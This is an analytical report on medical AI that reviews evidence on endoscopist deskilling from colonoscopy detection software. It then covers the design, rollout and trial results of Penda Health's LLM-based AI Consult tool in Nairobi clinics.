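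The number of diagnostic colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with the software. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that tired or hurried endoscopists might have found fewer adenomas. But the endoscopists may not have been busier overall, because Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Those patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. The study had no data on how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped test Osmani's explanation.

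Endoscopists using the software found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%). This is also below the original 28.4%, which is a reason to suspect that something else changed. If the software had helped as much as in the pooled trials and nothing else had changed, the rate would have been about 34%. Either the software did little at these centres, or the patients or the endoscopists' work had changed in a way that lowered detection both with and without the software.

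Another interpretation, from Budzyń and colleagues, is that randomised trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit. If using the software makes endoscopists worse at working without it, the control groups may have done worse than normal. This could happen only in trials where the same endoscopists worked both with and without it, and Zhou points out that someone would have to check each trial's design.

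Three months is also a short time for someone with 27 years' experience to lose a skill, so a change in habits is more plausible. Endoscopists who expect the software to mark polyps with a box may search less actively, and may not fully return to their old habits on days without it. Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes moved less when they watched colonoscopy video with the software, and a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. A habit might be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but either can lead to a missed adenoma.

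In their reply to letters about the study, the researchers called it hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is real. Sánchez also calls it an early signal. The study provides good evidence that detection fell, but only weakly supports the software as the cause.

### Later studies of unaided detection

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't require a pathologist's report.

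| Endoscopists | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 past colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced group found more polyps with the software, but there is no sign that they kept the gain. Their rate after the software was removed looks higher mainly because those who found the most polyps did more of the final examinations. Adjusted for this, the odds ratio compared with the first period was 1.03. For the experienced group it was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end of that interval would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the study can't exclude a moderate loss.

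Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish result differs because those endoscopists were still using the software on other days, and that the effect may fade once the software is gone. But endoscopists in a Japanese study also worked both with and without the software. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,712 matched patients at one centre where half the rooms had it. Unaided detection did not decline over three years, and it improved among endoscopists who had started with high detection rates. Three years of practice could have hidden a small loss, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an otherwise favourable editorial, notes that the study team included developers of the software.

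Henry and East suggest that the software's boxes may distract endoscopists from serious growths, because invasive cancers in the Japanese data were more common in the examinations without the software (1.8% against 0.7%). *Reply to Henry and East*, by Okumura's group, gives the counts as 31 cancers without the software and 16 with it. With 2,356 patients in each group, those counts would be 1.3% and 0.7%, so the published percentages probably use a different total, such as the number of adenomas found. The difference is still larger than chance would usually produce. But the cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across, and an endoscopist is unlikely to overlook something that size because of a box elsewhere on the screen, so the patients in the two groups probably differed.

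Few studies outside colonoscopy have directly tested unaided skill. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* surveyed lung specialists about the risk but did not test them. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade and, when it was gone, had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. That is closer to true skill loss than anything three months of colonoscopy could show. Lenharo also reports a randomised trial of 52 software engineers, in which those who had used an AI assistant for a coding task scored 50% on a quiz about it, compared with 67% for the others. Those who used the assistant had failed to learn something new, which is a different problem from forgetting and matters most for trainees.

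### When the software is unavailable

In the formula for remaining errors, an outage sets the checker's sensitivity to zero, so patients are exposed to the endoscopist's full error rate, including any increase that the software has caused. Suppose the software raises detection by 8 percentage points when it is on, as in the pooled trials, and lowers it by 6 when it is off, as in Poland. If it is on for a share v of examinations, the average change in percentage points is

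8v − 6(1 − v)

This is positive when v is above 43%. A hospital whose software fails for 1% of examinations would still gain 7.9 points on average, so rare outages are a poor reason to reject it. But patients examined during an outage would be worse off than if the hospital had never bought the software, and so would the patients of an endoscopist who moves to a hospital without it. If the software also caused the low Polish rate on days when it was on, detection would be worse than before at any value of v.

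Doctors don't need to preserve every skill. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon quoted in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Over 15 or 20 years, surgeons learned to handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen. The skill of searching the bowel is harder to give up, because the endoscopist still has to point the camera at every part of the lining and notice the polyps that the software misses.

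### Which countermeasures have been tested

The most common proposal is to schedule regular work with the software off. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend this and separate audits of performance with and without AI in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study. But the Polish endoscopists still did 47% of examinations without the software after it was introduced. If the software caused the fall, that much unaided work didn't prevent it. The Japanese endoscopists also did much of their work unaided and showed no decline. Neither study had a group that always used the software, so neither can show whether the unaided work helped.

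Slightly more evidence supports training, but none of it directly tests whether experienced doctors keep their skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees taught with the software later did better in independent colonoscopies than those taught conventionally. The study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists, so differences in talent could explain the result. Clinicians in Nairobi who used AI Consult, an LLM checker, also appear to have learned from its alerts.

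Another approach is to train endoscopists in how they search the screen. GastroAGI's *EYE-SIGHT Trial*, a company's summary of a randomised trial, reports that endoscopists found more adenomas when they received live feedback on whether they were looking towards the edges of the screen. This could counteract the narrower gaze in the eye-tracking experiment, but the trial tested detection while endoscopists were receiving feedback, and nobody has shown that the feedback protects those who use detection software. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

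For now, hospitals can at least monitor unaided detection. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 825 unaided examinations before introducing AI and as many after. The endoscopists in the Polish study averaged about 42 before and 34 after, so an audit could detect a decline across a large department but would rarely identify which doctors had declined.

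## How AI Consult was built and introduced in Nairobi clinics

AI Consult is an LLM checker that reviews a whole clinic visit, from the patient's first complaint to the prescription. Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, introduced it in 2024 and redesigned it a year later. Few developers of medical AI have described their failed designs as openly as Penda has, or published their full prompts, the written instructions given to the model. Most of this account comes from *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, by Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), nearly all of whom work for Penda or OpenAI. OpenAI makes the underlying model and paid for the study.

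### Clinical officers and the first rule-based prompts

Penda's clinics are open day and night and receive more than 1,000 visits a day. Clinical officers see most of the patients. After three years of training and a supervised year of practice, they work on their own, treating patients of all ages with almost any complaint. Kenya relies on them because doctors are scarce. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of doctors in sub-Saharan Africa at about 0.3 per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

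Penda moved to electronic records in 2017 and added rule-based reminders in 2019 and 2020, which followed decision trees for some common conditions. Within a year, Penda's clinicians were following national guidelines more than 90% of the time, compared with a national baseline of 40%. Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time, so the reminders can't be credited with the whole difference. Clinical officers also continued to make mistakes in taking histories, diagnosing and treating patients with conditions the decision trees didn't cover.

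### Version 1 waited for a request

An LLM can comment on any condition a clinician writes about. In the first version of AI Consult, from February 2024, the clinician clicked a button in the patient's record and chose what kind of advice to request. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) lists four options: a full review, a short summary, a treatment plan and, from September, feedback on the notes. Penda added the summary after clinicians complained that the full answers were too long, and it became the most popular choice.

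Korom and colleagues report that clinicians used version 1 in only about 60% of visits. Obong'o and colleagues analysed system logs and found even lower use, rising from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. The 60% may be from a later period, or it may exclude visits in which nobody would ask for advice, such as those only for a laboratory test.

Asking for advice interrupted the consultation, and clinicians often didn't ask when a case looked familiar. This is a serious weakness in a tool meant to catch errors, because a clinician who is confident in a wrong diagnosis has no reason to ask. Suppose the model would flag 80% of errors if it reviewed every visit. If clinicians request a review in 60% of visits, and errors are equally common in the rest, it would flag 48% of all errors. It would flag even fewer if clinicians skipped reviews when they were confident but wrong.

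Penda's quality team also audited 100 randomly chosen cases from version 1. They gave 64 of the model's answers the top score of 5, 21 a score of 4 and 14 a neutral 3, and one case had too little documentation to judge. They found no harmful advice, although with a sample this small the true rate could have been as high as about 3%. They also found many cases in which a clinician had asked for advice, received a correct answer and not acted on it, a problem that making the reviews automatic would not solve.

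### What happens during a visit in version 2

Penda began using version 2 with patients in January 2025. This version automatically reviews the record at five points. Whenever the clinician finishes typing in a key field and moves to another part of the record, the software sends what the clinician has written so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Each of the five checks has its own prompt, which describes the clinic, summarises the relevant guidelines, defines three levels of severity and gives a worked example of each. GPT-4o must return one colour, a reason and a suggested action. The table paraphrases some of these examples.

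| Check | Example of a red result | Example of a yellow result |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs and main complaint | A 4-year-old has a cough and trouble breathing, but the record has no breathing rate | A 4-year-old has mild stomach pain, but nobody has measured the child's arm for signs of malnutrition |
| Clinical notes | A 4-year-old has a high fever and severe headache, but the notes don't mention a check for a stiff neck | A woman has lower abdominal pain, but the notes don't mention her periods or urinary symptoms |
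| Tests | The clinician orders a stool test for severe chest pain | The clinician tests a sore throat for bacteria but orders no blood count, although the patient looks pale |
| Diagnosis | The clinician diagnoses a bladder infection, but fever and flank pain suggest a kidney infection | The clinician diagnoses appendicitis, which is plausible but unconfirmed |
| Treatment | A severely dehydrated 2-year-old receives only paracetamol | A child with mild pneumonia receives antibiotics for three days instead of five |

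A green result appears as a tick, and a yellow one as a ringing bell, which is a passive alert. Only a red result interrupts the clinician, with a pop-up that they must acknowledge before continuing. They can then leave the decision unchanged, so the pop-up isn't a hard stop.

In one case, a clinician diagnosed tonsillitis in a vomiting two-year-old whose blood test showed anaemia. AI Consult gave a red alert because the diagnosis omitted the anaemia, and the clinician added it. In another case, from a report carried by Michigan Public (2026), a clinical officer listened to an infant's heart after a yellow alert and heard a sign of a possible defect, which a specialist later confirmed.

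GPT-4o receives only what the clinician has typed. It can flag that the notes mention no heart examination, but if a clinician misses a murmur and writes that the heart sounds are normal, the model cannot detect the error. Detection software for mammograms has an advantage here because it analyzes the image itself.

Penda relied on the prompts for local knowledge instead of training the model on Kenyan patients. The prompts specify that a certain brand is a cough syrup, not an antibiotic, and that GPT-4o shouldn't mark clinicians down for omitting tests that only a larger hospital can do. Clinical staff can read and edit these instructions without a machine-learning team. But long prompts can contain contradictions. The prompt for vital signs classifies a breathing complaint with no recorded breathing rate as yellow in one place and red in another, so the same omission might interrupt one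 clinician and not the next.

### Problems that appeared in testing

Penda first intended to call the model only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward. Penda instead had the model check each field when the clinician moved on from it, so the advice came earlier. The advice still came too late when clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so Penda had to coach them to type during the visit.

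The new triggers created a loop of alerts. A clinician might be halfway through the notes when a red alert appeared about an earlier field. When the clinician clicked to acknowledge it, the software treated the click as leaving the notes and sent the unfinished text for review. GPT-4o then found the notes incomplete, which could produce another red alert. The engineers changed the software so that acknowledging an alert no longer triggered a review.

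Setting the threshold for red took more work. The clinicians with access to AI Consult received 155,450 responses in 20,589 visits, or about 7.5 per visit. Even if each response had only a 5% chance of being a false red, independent of the others, about a third of visits would have at least one.

Early prompts led AI Consult to raise red alerts when notes lacked details of the patient's history. The requests were medically reasonable, but meeting them would have required much longer notes than anyone at Penda wrote. The revised prompt reserves red for serious gaps and gives a missing sexual history in a patient with a mild sore throat as an example of what to let pass. Penda still had AI Consult raise red alerts for missing vital signs, because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes another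 false trigger discovered only after launch. AI Consult was flagging missing blood pressure readings in children, which Penda doesn't routinely take.

The first design had only red pop-ups. Penda added the yellow bell so that the model could point out moderate problems without interrupting. It added the green tick because clinicians couldn't tell whether the model had found nothing wrong or was still working, so they waited.

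However, a green tick can reassure clinicians too much. Independent doctors later rated a sample of visits and found a treatment error in 33.6% of those where the last treatment check was green. Clinicians can take the tick as confirmation that the software is running, but not as a second opinion that the treatment is right.

The early tests also had not revealed how slow responses could be. When Penda's staff watched clinicians at work in every clinic, they found that advice was arriving too late to be useful, partly because so many clinicians were now using the model at once. The engineers rewrote the software, and the average response time fell to under three seconds.

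Clinicians could rate each response with a thumbs up or down. Thumbs-down ratings fell from about 13% in the first two weeks to between 4% and 7% after that, which suggests that the changes helped. With version 1, only 0.5% of ratings were negative, probably because people are more forgiving of advice they have asked for. Clinicians left most responses unrated in both versions.

### Why Penda chose the faster model

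Penda chose GPT-4o for its speed, because advice that arrived after the clinician had moved on would do little good. A reasoning model does better on difficult medical questions but takes longer, because it works through a problem at length before answering.

The formula for remaining errors shows when a faster model is the right choice even though it flags fewer errors. As an invented example, suppose a slow model flags 90% of errors and clinicians correct 40% of those, because the advice often comes too late. This removes 36% of errors. A faster model that flags only 80% removes 40% if clinicians correct half of those. Korom and colleagues don't report a direct comparison of the two kinds of model in the clinics.

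The choice of GPT-4o also reflects the models available in early 2025. AI Consult uses a general model with written instructions, so Penda can replace GPT-4o when a better model is fast enough. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle, since the model cost about four US cents per patient in a later trial.

### Shadow mode and the left-in-red rate

Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to version 2. For the others, it ran AI Consult in shadow mode, in which the software calls the model and logs the result but shows the clinician nothing. Penda could then see which alerts the second group would have received, and whether those clinicians fixed the problems on their own.

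The main measure was the left-in-red rate, the share of visits in which the last result of at least one check was red. If the clinician changes the record after a red alert, the software runs the check again, and the new result is usually yellow or green. A visit counts as left in red if the clinician changes nothing or if the result is still red after the change.

In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts left only slightly fewer visits in red than those who couldn't, with both groups between 35% and 40%. The hidden alerts in shadow mode showed that many red alerts would have turned green anyway, for instance because the clinician was about to enter the missing breathing rate. Without shadow mode, Penda might have counted every change from red to green as a success.

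A high left-in-red rate can mean that clinicians didn't see the alerts, dismissed them unread, or read them and disagreed. During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult had generated several red alerts, recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda couldn't establish whether the clinician had seen them, because red alerts were not appearing reliably at the time and the software did not yet record acknowledgements.

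### Coaching, peer champions and rankings

Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts, found most of them sound, and concluded that clinicians should act on more of them. From March 2025 they ran a campaign that Korom and colleagues call active deployment. Each clinic had a peer champion, a respected clinician who showed colleagues how to use the tool. In training sessions, staff discussed real cases in which a red alert had improved a patient's care. Managers also sent each clinician their left-in-red rate and their decile among their peers. Many were surprised by how they compared. Penda publicly recognised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well.

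The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed near 40% among those in shadow mode, who couldn't. Penda was also making the alerts faster and more reliable, so the fall can't be credited to the coaching alone. The steady rate in shadow mode rules out explanations that would have affected both groups, such as a change in the patients.

Clinicians with AI Consult also triggered fewer red alerts. By the end, about 35% of their visits started with a red result in at least one check, compared with 45% to 50% in the shadow group. Comparing these figures with the left-in-red rates suggests that clinicians cleared roughly 40% of red visits when they could see the alerts and 10% to 20% when they couldn't. These are estimates, because a visit that didn't start red can also turn red later.

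The campaign didn't fully succeed with every clinician. The clinician at the 10th percentile went from leaving 20% of visits in red to leaving none. Those with the highest rates improved early on but then partly slipped back, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had lost interest in the tool.

### When clearing the alert becomes the goal

A clinician can clear a red alert by correcting a mistake, but also by adding a sentence to the notes or by following advice that is wrong. All three count as successes in the left-in-red rate. Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target, applies here. Korom and colleagues mention it as a possible reason why LLMs' grades of the visits showed a larger benefit from AI Consult than human doctors' grades did. By the end, clinicians who could see the alerts wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared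 with 490 for those who could not. Some of the extra text probably recorded better examinations, and some may have been added just to clear alerts.

Clinicians also described alerts they thought were wrong. One complained that prescribing an injection triggered a red alert even after they had recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. A clinician in this position can either switch to tablets, which the patient will vomit, or keep the injection and get a worse score.

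The doctors' ratings of the visits partly test whether the colours track real errors. The doctors didn't know which clinicians had used AI Consult. The table shows how often they found an error, grouped by the last result of the corresponding check.

| Check | Last result red | Last result yellow | Last result green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
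| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

Red results were associated with more errors for three of the checks. There was no visible association for tests, so rewarding clinicians for clearing those alerts may lead to extra tests without better care. However, the raters often disagreed and few visits ended with a red result for tests, which could have hidden a real association.

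The later trial, which used an almost identical tool, provides better evidence about wrong alerts. Agweyu and colleagues had an expert panel review 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Since about 22 alerts were rated safe and appropriate for every one that wasn't, leaving aside the neutral ones, Penda had good reason to encourage clinicians to act on more of them.

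Those figures also suggest how far a clinic should try to reduce the share of visits left in red. If 35% of visits start with one red alert and 4.2% of those alerts are bad, about 1.5% of visits involve bad advice. A clinician who followed all the good advice and rejected all the bad would leave those visits in red. A clinic with a rate of 20% can therefore improve a lot before the target starts to reward bad decisions. A clinician who leaves no visits in red may be very good, or may be following the model's advice even when it is wrong.

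The trial added no incentives, and clinicians fully followed only 195 of the 1,000 alerts, partly followed 573 and ignored 232. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases, and in at least 484 of these the clinician had followed the advice fully or partly. Most of the advice was sound, so many clinicians had probably followed some of it but left out something important. A partial correction might turn a red result yellow, and the visit would then count as a success in the left-in-red rate.

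Penda could reduce these risks by asking clinicians to give a brief reason when they leave an alert red, and by having a senior colleague review a sample of cleared and uncleared alerts. A justified refusal would then count in the clinician's favour. Penda's managers can already see the model's output and the final notes for more than 8,000 calls a day, so these changes would mainly require reviewers' time.

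## What two studies of AI Consult found

Penda's left-in-red rate measured whether clinicians responded to AI Consult. Two studies in 2025 tested whether the tool reduced errors and helped patients. In the first, doctors who read the notes found fewer errors when clinicians had the tool. In the second, researchers phoned patients during the two weeks after their visits and found that the tool made no clear difference to how they fared.

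### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues studied the rollout of version 2 at 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda had randomly chosen which clinicians in each clinic got the tool, and the study included 57 clinicians with it and 49 without. The abstract gives the total as 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579.

OpenAI selected 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, to read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The doctors knew nothing about AI Consult or which clinicians had it. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a score of 1 or 2 as an error. The table covers visits from 1 March, when Penda's coaching campaign began. Its error rates are calculated from the paper's relative reductions and numbers needed to treat, meaning the number of visits with the tool for each error avoided.

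| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with it | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | Number needed to treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) | 11 |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) | 14 |

Visits with the same clinician tend to resemble each other, which makes a simple comparison look more certain than it is. When the researchers accounted for this, the reduction in testing errors was no longer statistically significant, but the other three reductions still were. Clinicians with the tool also took longer, a median of 16.4 minutes per visit compared with 13.0. Over a shift of 20 patients, that difference would add more than an hour.

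The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. Two of them independently scored each of 1,387 visits, and their scores were within one point of each other 66% to 78% of the time, depending on the category. Korom and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. It was between 0.22 and 0.29. For treatment, where about half the visits had an error, this means two doctors gave the same verdict about 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

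Random disagreement between raters usually makes a real difference between groups look smaller, so it doesn't explain the tool's apparent benefit, but a systematic bias could. The raters saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. Under the scoring guide, prescribing an antibiotic is a serious error if nothing in the notes justifies it. If two clinicians prescribe the same antibiotic but only one records the patient's inflamed tonsils, that clinician could therefore get a better score for treatment.

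The raters' lists of specific faults help to separate better notes from better decisions.

| Fault | Without the tool | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Key details missing from the history | 69.1% | 58.9% |
| Relevant examination not recorded | 45.2% | 34.3% |
| Advice or follow-up plan missing | 62.6% | 55.4% |
| Inappropriate medicine | 59.4% | 52.3% |
| Main diagnosis probably wrong | 26.5% | 23.2% |
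| Relevant additional diagnosis missing | 26.7% | 27.0% |
| Right medicine, wrong dose | 13.7% | 14.1% |
| Needed escalation of care missing | 11.1% | 10.7% |
| Unjustified tests | 13.9% | 15.8% |

The largest reductions were in gaps in the notes. Chance could easily explain the differences in the last four rows. But inappropriate medicines fell by seven percentage points, and better notes probably don't explain the whole drop. In one case, a clinician had prescribed metronidazole, an antimicrobial, for a toddler with diarrhoea. AI Consult gave a red alert because there was no sign of an infection that the drug would treat, and the clinician removed the prescription.

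Examining the patients would give a better answer than reading the notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of LLM support at two Nigerian clinics. The evaluation used on-site doctors and laboratory tests, and a laboratory result doesn't depend on how fully the clinician writes up the visit.

OpenAI's role is another reason for caution, since the company paid for the Nairobi study and took part in the analysis and reporting. Blinding the raters kept them from knowingly favouring the tool. The researchers have published their analysis code, but privacy rules prevent them from releasing the patient data, so outsiders can't fully check the results.

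### Signs that clinicians learned from the alerts

During the study, the share of visits that started with a red result fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool but stayed steady in the comparison group. A clinician sees the first result for a category only after filling in that part of the record, so Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes.

Red results also became less common in the history checks, which come first in a visit, so some learning seems likely. Alerts earlier in the same visit could have improved only the later entries. Clinicians may have learned to ask better questions, or just which details to include in the notes to avoid red results. The researchers didn't take the tool away, so they couldn't test whether the improvement would last without it.

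### The randomised trial

Agweyu and colleagues began their trial at Penda's 16 clinics on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and had enrolled 9,691 patients by mid-July. They excluded routine check-ups and patients who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral.

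Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group they were in. The main outcome was treatment failure, meaning the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two members of a panel of six family doctors judged each reported event, and a third settled any remaining disagreement.

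Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). But after the researchers accounted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

### Why the adjusted result points the other way

The two groups of patients came from different mixes of clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at clinics like Zimmerman for other reasons, such as sicker patients, the group with the tool would look worse overall even if the tool helped at every clinic. The made-up example below shows how.

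| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 12 of 300 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 300 (1.0%) | 13 of 1,000 (1.3%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,300 (2.5%) | 25 of 1,300 (1.9%) |

The tool reduces failures by about a quarter at each clinic, but the combined rate is higher with it because most patients in the tool group attend Clinic A, where failures are more common. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion. A few clinicians with unusually many failures could distort the combined rate in a similar way, and the trial's model also accounts for this. The paper gives the number of patients at each clinic but not the number of failures, so readers can't tell how much each explanation contributes.

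The adjusted result, which was the trial's main analysis, is the better estimate. In a further analysis, the estimate favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. The method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them, so this agreement is less convincing than it sounds.

The interval includes 1, so the trial didn't establish a benefit. At a failure rate of 2.0%, the interval runs from about nine fewer failures per 1,000 patients to nearly two more. The further analysis estimated five fewer, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A large increase in failures is therefore unlikely. The trial was designed to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, and a much larger benefit than that is also unlikely. The main interval just excludes a halving, but the range from the further analysis includes it.

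These limits depend on the adjustment. Without it, the interval for the odds ratio would be roughly 0.81 to 1.43, which includes considerable harm. The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the group with the tool and 29 in the other. That is a tiny share of all the patients, but it could affect the result because there were only 196 failures.

If 0.77 is the true odds ratio, a trial of this design would need about 40,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

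### Better ratings but little change in prescribing

The panel also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and gave higher ratings to those written by clinicians with the tool. The odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for the completeness of the notes. These results support the first study, and this time the raters were all doctors with experience in Kenya. But as in the first study, they were judging what clinicians had written.

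Agweyu and colleagues also counted specific decisions, and these hardly changed.

| Decision | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics for a fever of 38 °C or more | 110 of 145 (76%) | 135 of 170 (79%) |
| Malaria drugs despite a negative test or no test | 6 of 30 (20%) | 7 of 29 (24%) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) |
| Treatment started after that diagnosis | 23 of 132 (17%) | 36 of 153 (24%) |
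| Malnutrition diagnosed in children assessed for it | 49 of 130 (38%) | 43 of 120 (36%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but most of the groups were small. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in antibiotic use for fever from 79% to about 65%, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller fall. The table is therefore weak evidence that prescribing stayed the same, and no evidence that it improved much.

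Spending on antibiotics was 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, and using the model cost 4 cents, so Penda's patients would save more than the model costs. But the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and it leaves out the cost of developing the software and training staff. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both, so the tool may have taken less of clinicians' time than in the first study.

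The headline of the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* refers to the better ratings. It describes that secondary result fairly, but someone who read only the headline wouldn't learn that the main outcome showed no significant difference.

### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The panel judged 92% of the advice in 1,000 red alerts at least mostly safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate, but it considered 72% of clinicians' responses unjustified. The paper's flow diagram shows that the problem was usually that clinicians disregarded good advice.

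| Clinician's response | Alerts | Unsafe or inappropriate advice | Response judged justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 9 | 180 |
| Followed partly | 573 | 16 | 86 |
| Ignored | 232 | 17 | 18 |

In 701 of the 716 unjustified decisions, the clinician had ignored the advice or followed only part of it. The panel almost always approved when clinicians followed the advice in full.

Partial responses are common partly because one alert can contain several recommendations. In the first study, the alert about the two-year-old with anaemia also suggested looking for the cause and considering iron tests. The clinician added the diagnosis, but the final record shows no new tests. A reviewer could call that a partial response even though the clinician corrected the most important omission.

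Clinicians fully followed 180 of the 918 pieces of good advice, or 20%, and at least partly followed 78%. The response rate in the formula for remaining errors is between these two percentages, depending on how often a partial response fixed the main problem.

Clinicians could distinguish good advice from bad to some extent. They ignored 40% of the unsafe or inappropriate advice and 22% of the good advice. But they fully followed about a fifth of each kind, and at least partly followed 25 of the 42 pieces of bad advice.

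A companion paper, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), found a similar weakness in version 1. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). Of those recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes, though some may have matched what the clinician already planned to do. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits overall, so they seem to have been at least as willing to accept harmful advice as other advice. In 118 visits, however, the final notes fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first version.

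Penda's own audit of version 1 had found no harmful advice in 100 cases. If 7.8% of answers were harmful, a random sample of 100 would contain no harmful answers only about one time in 3,500, so the two groups of reviewers probably had different standards for harm. The 4% in the trial isn't directly comparable with either figure because that panel reviewed only red alerts from version 2.

Clinicians' approval of the tool doesn't show how well they used it. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*, Obong'o and colleagues' preprint on version 1, combined usage records with the views of 42 staff. Agweyu and colleagues report that it found clinical officers saw the tool as a useful aid that made them more thorough and left them in control. In the first study's survey, all 36 respondents who had the tool said it improved their care, but 21 of their colleagues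 didn't respond.

### Harms too rare to measure

The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events: 27 hospital admissions and six deaths. The panel attributed none of them to AI Consult. In the main analysis, 14 patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the group without it died or went to hospital. The interval for the odds ratio was 0.30 to 1.94, which is compatible with anything from a large reduction in the odds to nearly a doubling.

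Even with no harm found among 4,693 patients, the true rate of serious harm from the tool could still be as high as about one in 1,600, which would be around 250 cases a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. The panel could also have missed harm, because it is hard to tell whether a patient would have recovered with different advice.

Comparing rare events directly would require a much larger trial. Two outside academics calculated for the sponsor that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial. If six patients in 10,000 die, detecting even a halving of deaths would take about 160,000 patients.

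Individual cases suggest that the alerts could sometimes prevent serious harm. In the first study, a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse died after seeing a clinician who didn't have the tool. AI Consult, running in shadow mode, had generated several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs. Korom and colleagues judged both this death and that of the infant whose clinician may not have seen the alerts to be potentially preventable. But the tool failed to flag a drug that was unsafe in early pregnancy.

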